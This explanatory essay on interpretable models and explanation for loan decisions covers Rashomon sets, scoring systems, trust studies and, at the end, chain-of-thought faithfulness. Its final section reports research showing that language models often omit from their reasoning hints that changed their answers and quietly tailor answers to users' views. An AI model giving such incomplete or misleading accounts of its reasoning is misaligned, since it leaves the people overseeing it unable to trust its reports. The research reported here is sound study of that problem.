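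Real repayment is less predictable. Suppose that at each score from 63 to 82, only 11 of the 20 borrowers turn out as the cut-off of 72 predicts, while everyone else still does. The best cut-off is still 72, but it now makes 180 mistakes. Each point the bank moves the cut-off corrects nine predictions and spoils 11, so it adds only two mistakes. Every cut-off from 67 to 77 is within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy. If "simple" means a multiple of five, the bank can choose 70, with 184 mistakes, or 75, with 186.

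*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) generalises this argument. It assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, just as every whole-number cut-off is within two points of a multiple of five. If several separate neighbourhoods of that size fit inside the Rashomon set, each must contain a different simple model. In the example, the neighbourhood from 67 to 71 contains 70, and the one from 73 to 77 contains 75.

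Noise, the unpredictable part of the outcome, also helps in another way. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes complicated models do worse on new cases, because they fit accidents in the training data. The analyst therefore has to use a simpler family of models, and a larger share of that family is about equally good. In an August 2026 interview, Scallan's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin included loan decisions among the problems whose data are too noisy to support a complicated model.

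The theory guarantees a simple model only if the simple family of models can approximate the complicated one, and "simple" in a proof may mean a smoother curve, which a loan officer still might not understand. It also doesn't identify that model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a practical test, which is to run several very different learning methods on the data. If they perform about equally well, a large Rashomon set is likely.

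A large Rashomon set also means that an applicant's result can depend on which model the bank happened to choose. In the example, cut-offs of 70 and 75 are almost equally accurate, but an applicant with a score of 74 is approved under the first and refused under the second. The bank can explain either decision truthfully. Rudin told Scallan that analysts should look at the whole set to see which features matter in every good model and which matter only in some.

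### Rule lists and scoring systems

One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these rules applies:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

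Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two models have similar error rates on these data. A long questionnaire also creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, nearly three-quarters of 130-answer forms will contain at least one error.

A scoring system gives points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. In another of Rudin's examples, which predicts arrest within three years of release, a person gets a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 on release, among other things, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Totals run from −1 to 4, and the risks follow the formula

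$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-s}}$$

where $s$ is the total. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which means a risk of 50 per cent. A 45-year-old with none scores −1, which means 11.9 per cent. Anyone can see how heavily the system counts youth, and can argue that it shouldn't.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a larger scoring system from the same FICO files that IBM used. It sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group produces its own estimate of risk, and a weighted sum of the ten gives the final estimate. One group contains only the external risk score. In that group, everyone with a recorded score starts at −1.094 points, and more points mean more risk. The model adds 0.768 if the score is below 81, another 0.595 if below 76, another 0.748 if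 below 71, and another 0.782 if below 64.

Our homeowner's score of 65 therefore earns 1.017 points. Raising it to 71 would remove 0.748 points, but raising it only to 70 would change nothing. The homeowner can read this off the model without a separate explanation method. The researchers also required the added points to be zero or more, so a better risk score can never count against an applicant.

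### How IBM's researchers learn a rule

The one-sentence rule in IBM's toolkit comes from a method that Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) introduced in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*. The method learns rules made of clauses joined by "or", and each clause is a list of conditions joined by "and". The model predicts "bad" if the file meets every condition in at least one clause.

The difficulty is the number of possible clauses. Nine cut-offs for each of 23 features, each used in both directions, would give 414 conditions and more than 85,000 pairs of conditions, before counting longer clauses. Dash and colleagues state the ideal choice as

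$$\min_{w,\xi}\;\sum_{i\in\text{bad}}\xi_i+\sum_{i\in\text{good}}\sum_{k\in K_i}w_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i+\sum_{k\in K_i}w_k\ge 1\;(i\in\text{bad}),\quad \sum_k c_k w_k\le C$$

Here $w_k$ is 1 if the rule includes clause $k$ and 0 if not, and $K_i$ contains the clauses that file $i$ satisfies. The first sum counts the "bad" files that the rule misses. The second counts the chosen clauses that each "good" file wrongly satisfies. A clause's complexity, $c_k$, is one plus its number of conditions, and $C$ limits the rule's total complexity. The toolkit's loan rule has two clauses with two conditions each, so its complexity is 6.

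Column generation avoids listing every clause:

1. The computer starts with a few clauses and solves an easier version of the problem, in which it may include a fraction of a clause.
2. It searches for a missing clause that would improve the solution, and adds it.
3. It repeats these steps until it finds no such clause.
4. It chooses whole clauses from those it has collected.

For small datasets, the published method can prove that no better rule exists on the training data. According to Arya and colleagues, IBM's free toolkit replaces the method's commercial solver with a faster search that does not provide this proof.

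### Accuracy on the same loan files

Chen and colleagues compared their scoring system with other models, including IBM's rules, on the FICO files. They trained each model ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the files for testing.

| Model | Can a person follow its steps? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' scoring system | Yes | 73.8% |
| A simpler version without the ten groups | Yes | 73.6% |
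| XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees | No | 73.2% |
| Best of the neural networks | No | 73.1% |
| IBM's Boolean rules | Yes | 71.1% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between tests, about two percentage points. By the rule of thumb above, such near-ties suggest a large Rashomon set. Chen and colleagues had an interest in their own model's success, but they gave the black boxes the same prepared data, in which they had divided each feature into ranges chosen to separate good borrowers from bad ones. With the original features, the neural networks scored only 67 to 70 per cent.

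On these files, accuracy depends more on which kind of simple model is used than on whether the model is simple. *TIP* (2017) reports 73.4 per cent accuracy for XGBoost and 71.1 per cent for a single decision tree. In IBM's demonstration, a weighted sum with 36 terms reached 72.6 per cent, slightly better than the neural network that rejected the homeowner's application. A bank that chose IBM's Boolean rules over Chen and colleagues' system would make about 27 more mistakes per 1,000 applications, but its model would be much shorter.

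### When does simplicity cost accuracy?

McGrath and Jonker, writing for IBM, say there is often a trade-off between performance and interpretability. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA's announcement of its XAI programme, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units and is not based on data.

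Tests by Dash and colleagues support a position between these two. They compared their rules with random forests, black boxes that combine many decision trees, on 15 public datasets. The forests were more accurate on ten, but never by more than 3.6 percentage points. The rules were more accurate on the other five, by 9.4 points on one of them. A black box therefore often has a small advantage on tables of records, and a bank has to measure the difference on its own files.

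A simple model can also become more accurate because people understand it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. But when the team showed engineers simple models, the engineers spotted errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

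Building an interpretable model takes time and expertise, and finding the best short rule is a hard computational problem. Such a model can also be bad for business, since few customers would pay for each prediction from a three-line rule they can copy. Rudin has therefore suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would suit lending, because it would show regulators how much accuracy, if any, lenders would lose by using a simpler model.

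IBM's statement holds up much better for images and language. Rudin agrees that very complicated neural networks dominate both, and her theory explains why. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance has little effect on the correct label, and the Rashomon effect may be much weaker. A pixel also means nothing by itself, unlike a column of missed payments, so a short rule about pixels would be useless.

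Researchers have tried to give image models meaningful parts with concept bottlenecks. The model first scores concepts that people recognise, such as a bird's red wings, and then chooses a label from those scores alone. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues acknowledged in *Language in a Bottle* (2022) that such models often did worse than black boxes. The team used GPT-3, a language model, to write candidate concepts for each category, and CLIP, another network, to match the concepts with images. They reported accuracy similar to or better than that of black boxes. A person can follow the last step, from concepts to label, but still can't see how CLIP gets from pixels to concepts.

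### When a rule list is also a black box

In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton described two ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning a person can understand. The toolkit's one-sentence rule is both, because a person can check the homeowner's file with a few comparisons of familiar numbers.

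A list of 5,000 rules is decomposable because anyone can read each rule. But if the file matches only rule 3,000, a person working through the list in order has to check 2,999 others first. Even without a fixed order, an approval may mean that none of the 5,000 rules for refusal applied, and confirming that at five seconds a rule would take about seven hours. Our ten-unit loan network needs only 250 multiplications, so a person could work through it sooner, although its weights have no clear meaning. A rule list is therefore not always easier to follow than a neural network.

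Rudin notes that a large logical model, such as a long rule list, can still give short explanations. If the order of the rules doesn't matter, the bank can truthfully explain a refusal by quoting a single rule that the file satisfies. The homeowner still wouldn't know what to change, because a file that no longer satisfies that rule might be refused under another.

A model can need a separate explanation well before it has thousands of rules. When Dash and colleagues chose rules for accuracy alone, the average complexity was 4.5 on a diabetes dataset but about 124 on two others. Arya and colleagues question how interpretable even a weighted sum of tens of rules is, and expect it to take real effort to understand. Some of this complexity is avoidable. Rudin says older algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

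### Language models built to be interpretable

No language model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since each word it writes takes billions of calculations. The company Guide Labs has tried to make part of one decomposable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal summary of the text into three parts, so that the score $\ell_y$ of a possible token $y$ is

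$$\ell_y=\sum_{i}k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_{j}u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ measures how strongly the model detects known concept $i$, $K_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the concept, and $W_y$ is a list of weights for the token. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. For unknown concepts, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding quantities. The first term adds up the contributions of known concepts, which come from a library of more than 33,000 with labels that people can read. The second does the same for unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels. The third, a residual, covers whatever the concepts leave out. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

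Suppose the bank's recommendation contains the word "refuse", with a score of 4.3. In this invented example, 2.0 of the score comes from a concept labelled "late payments", 0.5 from other known concepts, 1.5 from unknown ones and 0.3 from the residual. A reader could see exactly how the last step produced the score, but not why the model detected late payments in the letter, because the layers that calculate the concepts are an ordinary neural network. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim people can understand the whole model.

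A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model's arithmetic would be correct, but a reader would miss part of what the concept contributes. In a blind test, people rated automatically written labels 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words associated with a concept, and labels written by people 3.50. These ratings show that the automatic labels are sensible, but not that they are complete.

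Steerling-8B also makes it easier to test which parts of a prompt mattered. It was trained to fill in hidden words, so it has a learned way to represent a missing word. A tester who hides "two missed payments" is giving the model a kind of input it was trained on, which avoids some of the difficulty other methods have in choosing what to put in place of the hidden words.

To build the concept library, Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. The base model averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. It did worst on a set of mathematics problems, where it scored 8.0 per cent and the best of the others scored 31.4. The others used between two and 16 times as much computing power in training, so the gap cannot be attributed to interpretability alone. In more controlled comparisons of smaller models,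 Madsen and colleagues found that adding concepts reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with model size. They predict the same for the largest models, but Steerling-8B is far smaller than those.

People also may not be able to use a readable concept to correct a mistake. In March 2026, *Interpretability without actionability* reported an outside test of Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers could replace Steerling-8B's concept scores with their own values while it ran. They concluded that intervening on a model's internals could not correct its errors, even when its internal representations were nearly perfect. Madsen and colleagues later reported that extra training made Steerling-8B better at expressing a concept when they added it, but correcting a wrong answer is a different task.

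## Do explanations help people know when to trust a model?

The bank's loan officers still have to decide when to overrule a model, even if they can read its steps. IBM promises that explanations will increase people's confidence in a model, but the officers need to trust it when it is right about an applicant and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people do this by giving thousands of them a model's advice, with or without an explanation, and recording their decisions.

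### Trust, understanding, prediction and decisions

To find out whether an explanation helped its officers, the bank could ask how much they trust the model or how well they feel they understand it. It could also have them predict the model's answer for a new file, or count how many of their final decisions were right. These four outcomes are easy to confuse because it seems natural that someone who understands a model should also trust it and use it well.

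People often feel they understand something better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) mentions this illusion as a reason for caution about users' own ratings of explanations. It also cites experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which neither such ratings nor people's results on substitute tasks predicted how well they made real decisions.

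Trusting a model is also different from relying on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. An officer with a long queue of applications may distrust the model and follow it anyway. If an explanation makes officers like a bad model more, their added trust is unwarranted because the model is no better than before.

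### How more trust can lead to worse decisions

In this invented example, the officers decide on 100 applications with the help of a model that is correct on 70 of them. The bank then adds an explanation that makes the officers trust the model more.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that officers follow (out of 70) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice that officers follow (out of 30) | 10 | 25 |
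| All advice that officers follow | 70 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 73 |

The officers now follow eight more correct recommendations, but also 15 more wrong ones. A survey would show that they trust the model more, and the bank might call the explanation a success.

More generally, let $a$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $r$ the share of its right advice that officers follow, and $w$ the share of its wrong advice that they follow. Then

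$$\text{share of correct decisions}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

If an explanation raises both $r$ and $w$, it improves decisions only when

$$a\,\Delta r>(1-a)\,\Delta w$$

where $\Delta$ stands for the increase. In the table, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is 0.15, so decisions get worse. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the same change in the officers' behaviour would make the two sides about 0.11 and 0.025, and decisions would improve. Whether extra trust is good therefore depends on the model, which an officer's feelings about it can't reveal.

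Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that doctors trusted an AI system too much in some cases and too little in others. The doctors diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated system that was right about 71 per cent of the time. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the system's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. These figures include only cases in which the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis. Simply raising or lowering the doctors' trust would have replaced one kind of error with the other.

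The bank should want appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

Counting correct decisions is not enough to measure appropriate reliance. If an officer and the model both correctly conclude that an applicant will pay late, the officer never had to judge the advice. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide before seeing the advice, then let them change their minds. When the person and the model disagree, the researchers calculate how often people switch if the advice is right and how often they keep their own answer if it is wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took this approach. Another ten checked only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, whatever they had thought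 at first.

### What the pooled studies compare

Three relevant meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, address different questions. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies of explainability and trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together.

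Haag and Vaccaro's team measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. An effect of 0.2 counts as small and one of 0.5 as medium. The table's last column gives I², the percentage of variation between results that chance differences between samples can't explain. A high I² means the average hides large differences between studies.

| Analysis | Comparison | Outcome | Pooled result | I² |
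|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | More against less explainability | Trust | Correlation of 0.19 | 78% |
| Haag | Explained advice against no advice | Correct decisions | +0.52 | 86% |
| Haag | Explained against unexplained advice | Correct decisions | +0.09 | 50% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | Task performance | +0.64 | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Task performance | −0.23 | 98% |

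A correlation of 0.19 is weak and means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in trust. Atf and Lewis don't specify whether their studies compared explained advice with unexplained advice or with no advice, and two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires. Some of the correlation could arise because people who already trust a system are more inclined to call it understandable. The result also doesn't show whether explanations improve people's decisions.

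Haag's two comparisons show why the choice of control group matters. One, with 4,589 participants, compared people who received advice with an explanation to people who received no advice. If results follow a bell curve, explained advice would lift an average unaided participant to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. But this includes the benefit of the advice itself. To isolate the effect of the explanation, Haag compared explained advice with the same kind of advice without an explanation. In that comparison, with 7,706 participants, the explanation would lift an average participant only to about the 54th percentile.

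Even this small benefit is uncertain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance by checking whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

Haag found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation either. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. A counterfactual might tell a homeowner what to change, but these results don't show that it helps an officer judge whether the model is right.

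Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually did better with AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Neither giving explanations nor showing how confident the system was made a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study by IBM researchers among those with disappointing results from combining people with AI. That study, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), tested both aids.

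Whether the person or the system was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the system was better, they did worse than the system alone by 0.54. Vaccaro's team illustrates this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks and a system that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the system, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the system.

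The likely reason is that people who know a subject well can also tell when the advice is wrong. If so, an experienced loan officer may benefit from a mediocre model, while a new recruit with the same model and explanations may only make its results worse.

### Does it help to see how a simple model works?

The studies in Haag's analysis mostly used post hoc explanations. Rudin would expect better results from a model that people can follow directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

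Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the model's weights, and the other half saw the model as a black box. All participants saw the same details of each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models nearly always gave the same price, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

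In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people given the eight-feature black box had in theirs. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

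The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see them. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, produced the same result.

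The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. People shown a black-box model had also wrongly assumed that it would allow for the layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price, and this may have pulled their own estimates down. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

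The fourth experiment tested the distraction theory. The researchers no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, and they warned some of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the weights again accepted more of the model's error than those with a black box. Both groups made better estimates when warned, and they did about equally well.

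These results do not refute Rudin's case for simple models. The researchers used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong, and a bank's developers could do the same. But the experiments show that an officer can know how a model works and still miss its mistakes. A note that the applicant's file is unusual may be more useful to the officer than a list of weights. The participants were not property experts, though, and they used only one kind of model on one task.

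### Do people read the explanations?

Spillner and colleagues set out to compare ways of presenting explanations but ended up studying whether people read them. Participants used data about 15 university students to predict which would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. The system was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw which features mattered, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written description.

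In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent did not follow the instruction. The explanation was for the easiest student case, and the system had agreed with everyone's first choice, so the participants had little reason to read on. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well. Other data also suggest that people read selectively. In about 45 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, and they took about half as long when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

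The 283 people in the analysis were right 65.5 per cent of the time at first and 72.3 per cent after they saw the system's suggestion. They would have scored about 73 per cent by always copying the system. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

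Written explanations made people much more likely to switch. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched 77 per cent of the time when the system was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, so the explanation hardly helped them tell the difference. People with AI experience switched 51 per cent of the time when it was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong.

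The comparison between formats has a weakness because the researchers tested the highlights in an earlier round, where they decided the system's answers in advance and then calculated which features fitted them, whereas the bar charts and texts described a real model, with contributions calculated by SHAP. The researchers also looked for these patterns after collecting the data, so the results are better as a source of hypotheses than as proof.

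### Why explanations so often fail to help

These experiments suggest why explanations may not help people know when to trust a model. People may skip an explanation because they already agree with the advice. This saves time, but they won't notice when they and the model are making the same mistake. They may also read the explanation and overlook something more important, as participants did when they saw the apartment model's weights.

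Another possibility is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Spillner's team compare this with chatbots that cite sources, where users notice a source but often don't open it. This would explain why the same text persuaded newcomers almost equally well whether the system was right or wrong. It would also make plausible explanations risky for the bank, since a fluent paragraph could make officers rely more on the model's mistakes even if it described the model accurately.

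Checking also takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they could gain. Suppose the model is wrong about one application in ten, and each mistake an officer misses adds 30 minutes of work later. If a check always catches the mistake, it saves three minutes per application on average. An officer who needs five minutes for each check would save time by accepting the model's advice. If an explanation reduces the check to one minute, the same officer has a good reason to do it. Raees and Papangelis describe a similar effect of stakes, with people less likely to overrely on AI when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

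The usual explanations do little to reduce this effort. SHAP can show an officer what influenced the model, but the officer still has to read the whole file to judge whether the homeowner will repay. An explanation that pointed to two missed payments in March would be quicker to check, because the officer could look them up and might find that the lender had recorded them by mistake.

### When explanations do help

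Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that explanations reduce overreliance when they make advice easy to check. This fits the small average effect in Haag's analysis, which may combine tasks where an explanation makes checking easier with tasks where it only adds reading.

Explanations may also help if people receive them at the right moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this with the doctors and with other participants who answered school science questions. When someone's trust fell below 5 out of 10, the system added a few sentences supporting its answer. People then rejected correct advice 13 to 31 per cent less often, and their final accuracy rose by 10 to 19 per cent. When trust was above 8, the system instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. People then accepted wrong advice 10 to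 23 per cent less often, and their accuracy rose by 8 to 20 per cent.

Showing the supporting sentences every time was less useful and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate. Most explanation software, however, works this way, giving every user the same kind of explanation for every case.

Some of the benefit may have come from extra time to think. People who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In a separate test with the science questions, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The method also requires a measure of how much each person trusts the system. The researchers asked people about their trust after every case because they could not reliably predict it from behaviour alone.

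In this experiment, a simulated system produced right and wrong answers at random, and GPT-4o, a language model, wrote reasons for or against each possible answer. These explanations did not describe how the system had reached its answers, so they would fail completely by the standard of faithfulness, yet they helped people make better decisions. The doctors needed evidence about the patient, and they could compare the reasons with the symptoms in front of them. A bank could likewise show its officers the strongest evidence for and against a refusal.

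Other measures encourage people to think before they accept advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, appropriate reliance improved when people had to decide for themselves first or were offered a second opinion, among other methods. Explanations based on features or examples had no effect. Spillner's team report that Buçinca and colleagues found that methods that force people to think reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. A bank that chose its software by asking officers which version they preferred might therefore reject the one that led to the best decisions.

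### Does explanation build trust, as IBM claims?

The evidence weakly supports IBM's claim if it means only that people tend to report more trust in systems that provide explanations. Atf and Lewis found a small positive correlation overall, but results from medicine are mixed. Rosenbacke's *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

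IBM's promise is much less convincing if "trust" means warranted trust, which is the kind a bank needs before it puts a model into production. When people already have the model's advice, adding explanations improves their decisions little or not at all on average, and some explanations make people more willing to accept the model's mistakes. DARPA's goal that users should "appropriately trust" their systems was therefore better than IBM's, but standard explanations have mostly not achieved it.

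Rudin and her co-authors, whom Atf and Lewis quote, make a more careful claim than IBM. They argue that an interpretable model may create distrust as well as trust, and that it only lets people decide which is justified. The apartment experiments are a problem for this claim too, because people who could see the model's weights were often worse at recognising when to distrust it.

Most of this evidence concerns people making quick decisions with a model's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used people without expertise in the task. Explanations may still help a developer looking for faults or a homeowner contesting a refusal. Haag also left out studies that gave people explanations after a task to learn from, as chess grandmasters have learned from the program AlphaZero.

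The bank can run its own experiment instead of relying on averages from other people's. It can give its officers old files from borrowers whose repayment record it knows, along with the model's advice, and show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the officers. It should then count separately how often each group accepts wrong advice and how often it rejects right advice. The old files would include only people the bank had lent to, so the bank would learn less about applicants like the homeowner, but it would learn far more than it would from a survey of how much its officers trust the model.

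## Can a language model explain its own answers?

A loan officer who gets advice from a language model can ask it why, without special software, and the model replies with reasons in clear English. Researchers have tested whether such reasons describe what produced the answer by changing what models read, what they write and what happens inside them.

### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It converts all the text so far into numbers, passes them through its layers and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the bank's model recommends "refuse", the word results from billions of calculations that appear nowhere in the text.

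When the officer asks why, the model again generates text one token at a time, this time from the application, its own recommendation and the new question. The explanation is therefore a new output, not a record of the earlier computation. The model has learned from human writing what reasons people give for refusing loans, so it can offer sensible ones however it arrived at the refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, although its internal computation worked differently.

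An explanation written after the answer can still be accurate. While writing it, the model can use internal results it calculated for the earlier text, which may contain information about the real reasons for the answer.

A chain of thought is different because it comes before the answer, and each written step becomes input for the next. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It can first write that the long side is 13, then read that number back and add the three sides to get 30. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud.

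The sentence "The applicant missed two payments" can contribute to a refusal if the model writes it before refusing, but it only comments on the refusal if the model writes it afterwards. Even a sentence written first may have no effect, because the model might give the same answer whatever it writes.

### The hint experiments

Researchers can test whether written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer:

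1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

At the bank, the hint could be a note from the branch manager saying, "I expect we'll turn this one down." If adding the note changes the recommendation from approval to refusal, but the reasoning covers only the homeowner's debts, the reasoning omits a cause of the change.

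Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that the models then often picked the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The pattern never appeared in the models' written explanations, which instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

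In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering would acknowledge a hint in the prompt when it had affected their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an officer shouldn't assume that a long explanation is complete.

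*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
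| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7 per cent, but it ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Models were more likely to acknowledge a leaked answer than the influence of an expert or of their own supposed earlier choice. This is a problem for the bank, where a manager's opinion is a much more likely influence than a leaked answer.

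DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model, so these results do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Scores also depend on the judging method. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent under a different procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models.

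Users may see even less than these rates suggest. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for hint-related keywords, which appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Keyword matching is crude, but the gap is so large that an officer who reads only the final answer could miss an influence that the model had mentioned in its reasoning.

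Real influences are often less obvious than a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Some prompts summarised the user's political views, and others included emails or notes that implied them. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the views. If an officer's old messages show a dislike of self-employed applicants, a model might adapt its advice to that dislike without saying so.

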